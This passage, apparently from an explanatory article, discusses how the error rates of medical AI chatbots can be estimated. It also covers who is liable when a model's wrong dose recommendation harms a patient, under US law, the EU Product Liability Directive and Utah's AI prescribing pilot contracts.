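Outsiders can't calculate a general chatbot's error rate because they know neither how many answers it gave nor how many were wrong. The companies have the conversations, but even they rarely learn what the user's bottle contained or how much a child swallowed. Doctronic's free health chat is anonymous by default, which protects privacy but makes it hard to follow up on users.

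Reported errors are a poor substitute. The Doctronic agreement requires the company to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", and many patients will never connect a bad week with a wrong dose. In the filmed emergencies, clinicians later identified only two of 52 errors. If users of an assistant noticed errors at the same rate, ten reports would stand for:

10 × 52 ÷ 2 = 260 errors

That ratio comes from simulated emergencies and may be quite wrong for parents at home, but it shows that a short list of incidents proves little. More reports can be a good sign if staff have become better at reporting.

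A hospital can estimate the assistant's error rate by having a pharmacist do an independent double check of the answers to a random sample of logged questions. If three answers in a sample of 1,000 are wrong, the rate is about 0.3%, with a plausible range from below 0.1% to almost 0.9%. The hospital should also send a fixed set of test questions through the live system every day, because a supplier's update can change the answers overnight.

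### Who is liable

Under current US law, the clinician is usually the person mainly liable. Xu illustrates this with another invented case, an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL. A hospital's model recommends the full 5 mg of apixaban and cites a guideline that doesn't exist. The doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed. The doctor would be mainly liable for not checking the recommendation.

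A legal doctrine called the learned intermediary supports this position. Under it, a drug company has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor can judge the risks. Xu argues that the doctrine fits language models poorly, because a busy doctor may be less able than the developer to detect convincing but made-up information. Xu would instead base liability on how independently the system acts. The clinician would be liable for a simple aid, and the developer would face strict liability, without proof of negligence, for a system that acts on its own. For systems in between, the developer would share liability if the model had made up convincing evidence that the doctor couldn't realistically check.

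For many doses, that last condition is hard to meet. The patient in Xu's example satisfies all three criteria for the lower dose, and a doctor could confirm this from the prescribing information in a minute. The argument for sharing liability is stronger when checking is only a formality. Xu describes a system whose "low-risk" assessments clinicians accept 99% of the time, and suggests that the law should consider treating it as acting alone. Checking could also become a formality at a hospital that asks a pharmacist to approve hundreds of doses an hour.

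The hospital may be liable too, especially if it has rewritten the prompt or connected its own drug database. A wrong syrup strength in that database is the hospital's error, even if the model made no mistakes.

In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured patient can claim against the maker without proving negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

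Utah puts responsibility on the company and the named doctor. Companies must insure against the AI's errors or set aside their own funds, and patients keep their right to sue. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticized the Doctronic contract as unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is more explicit and bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm that the AI's output causes.
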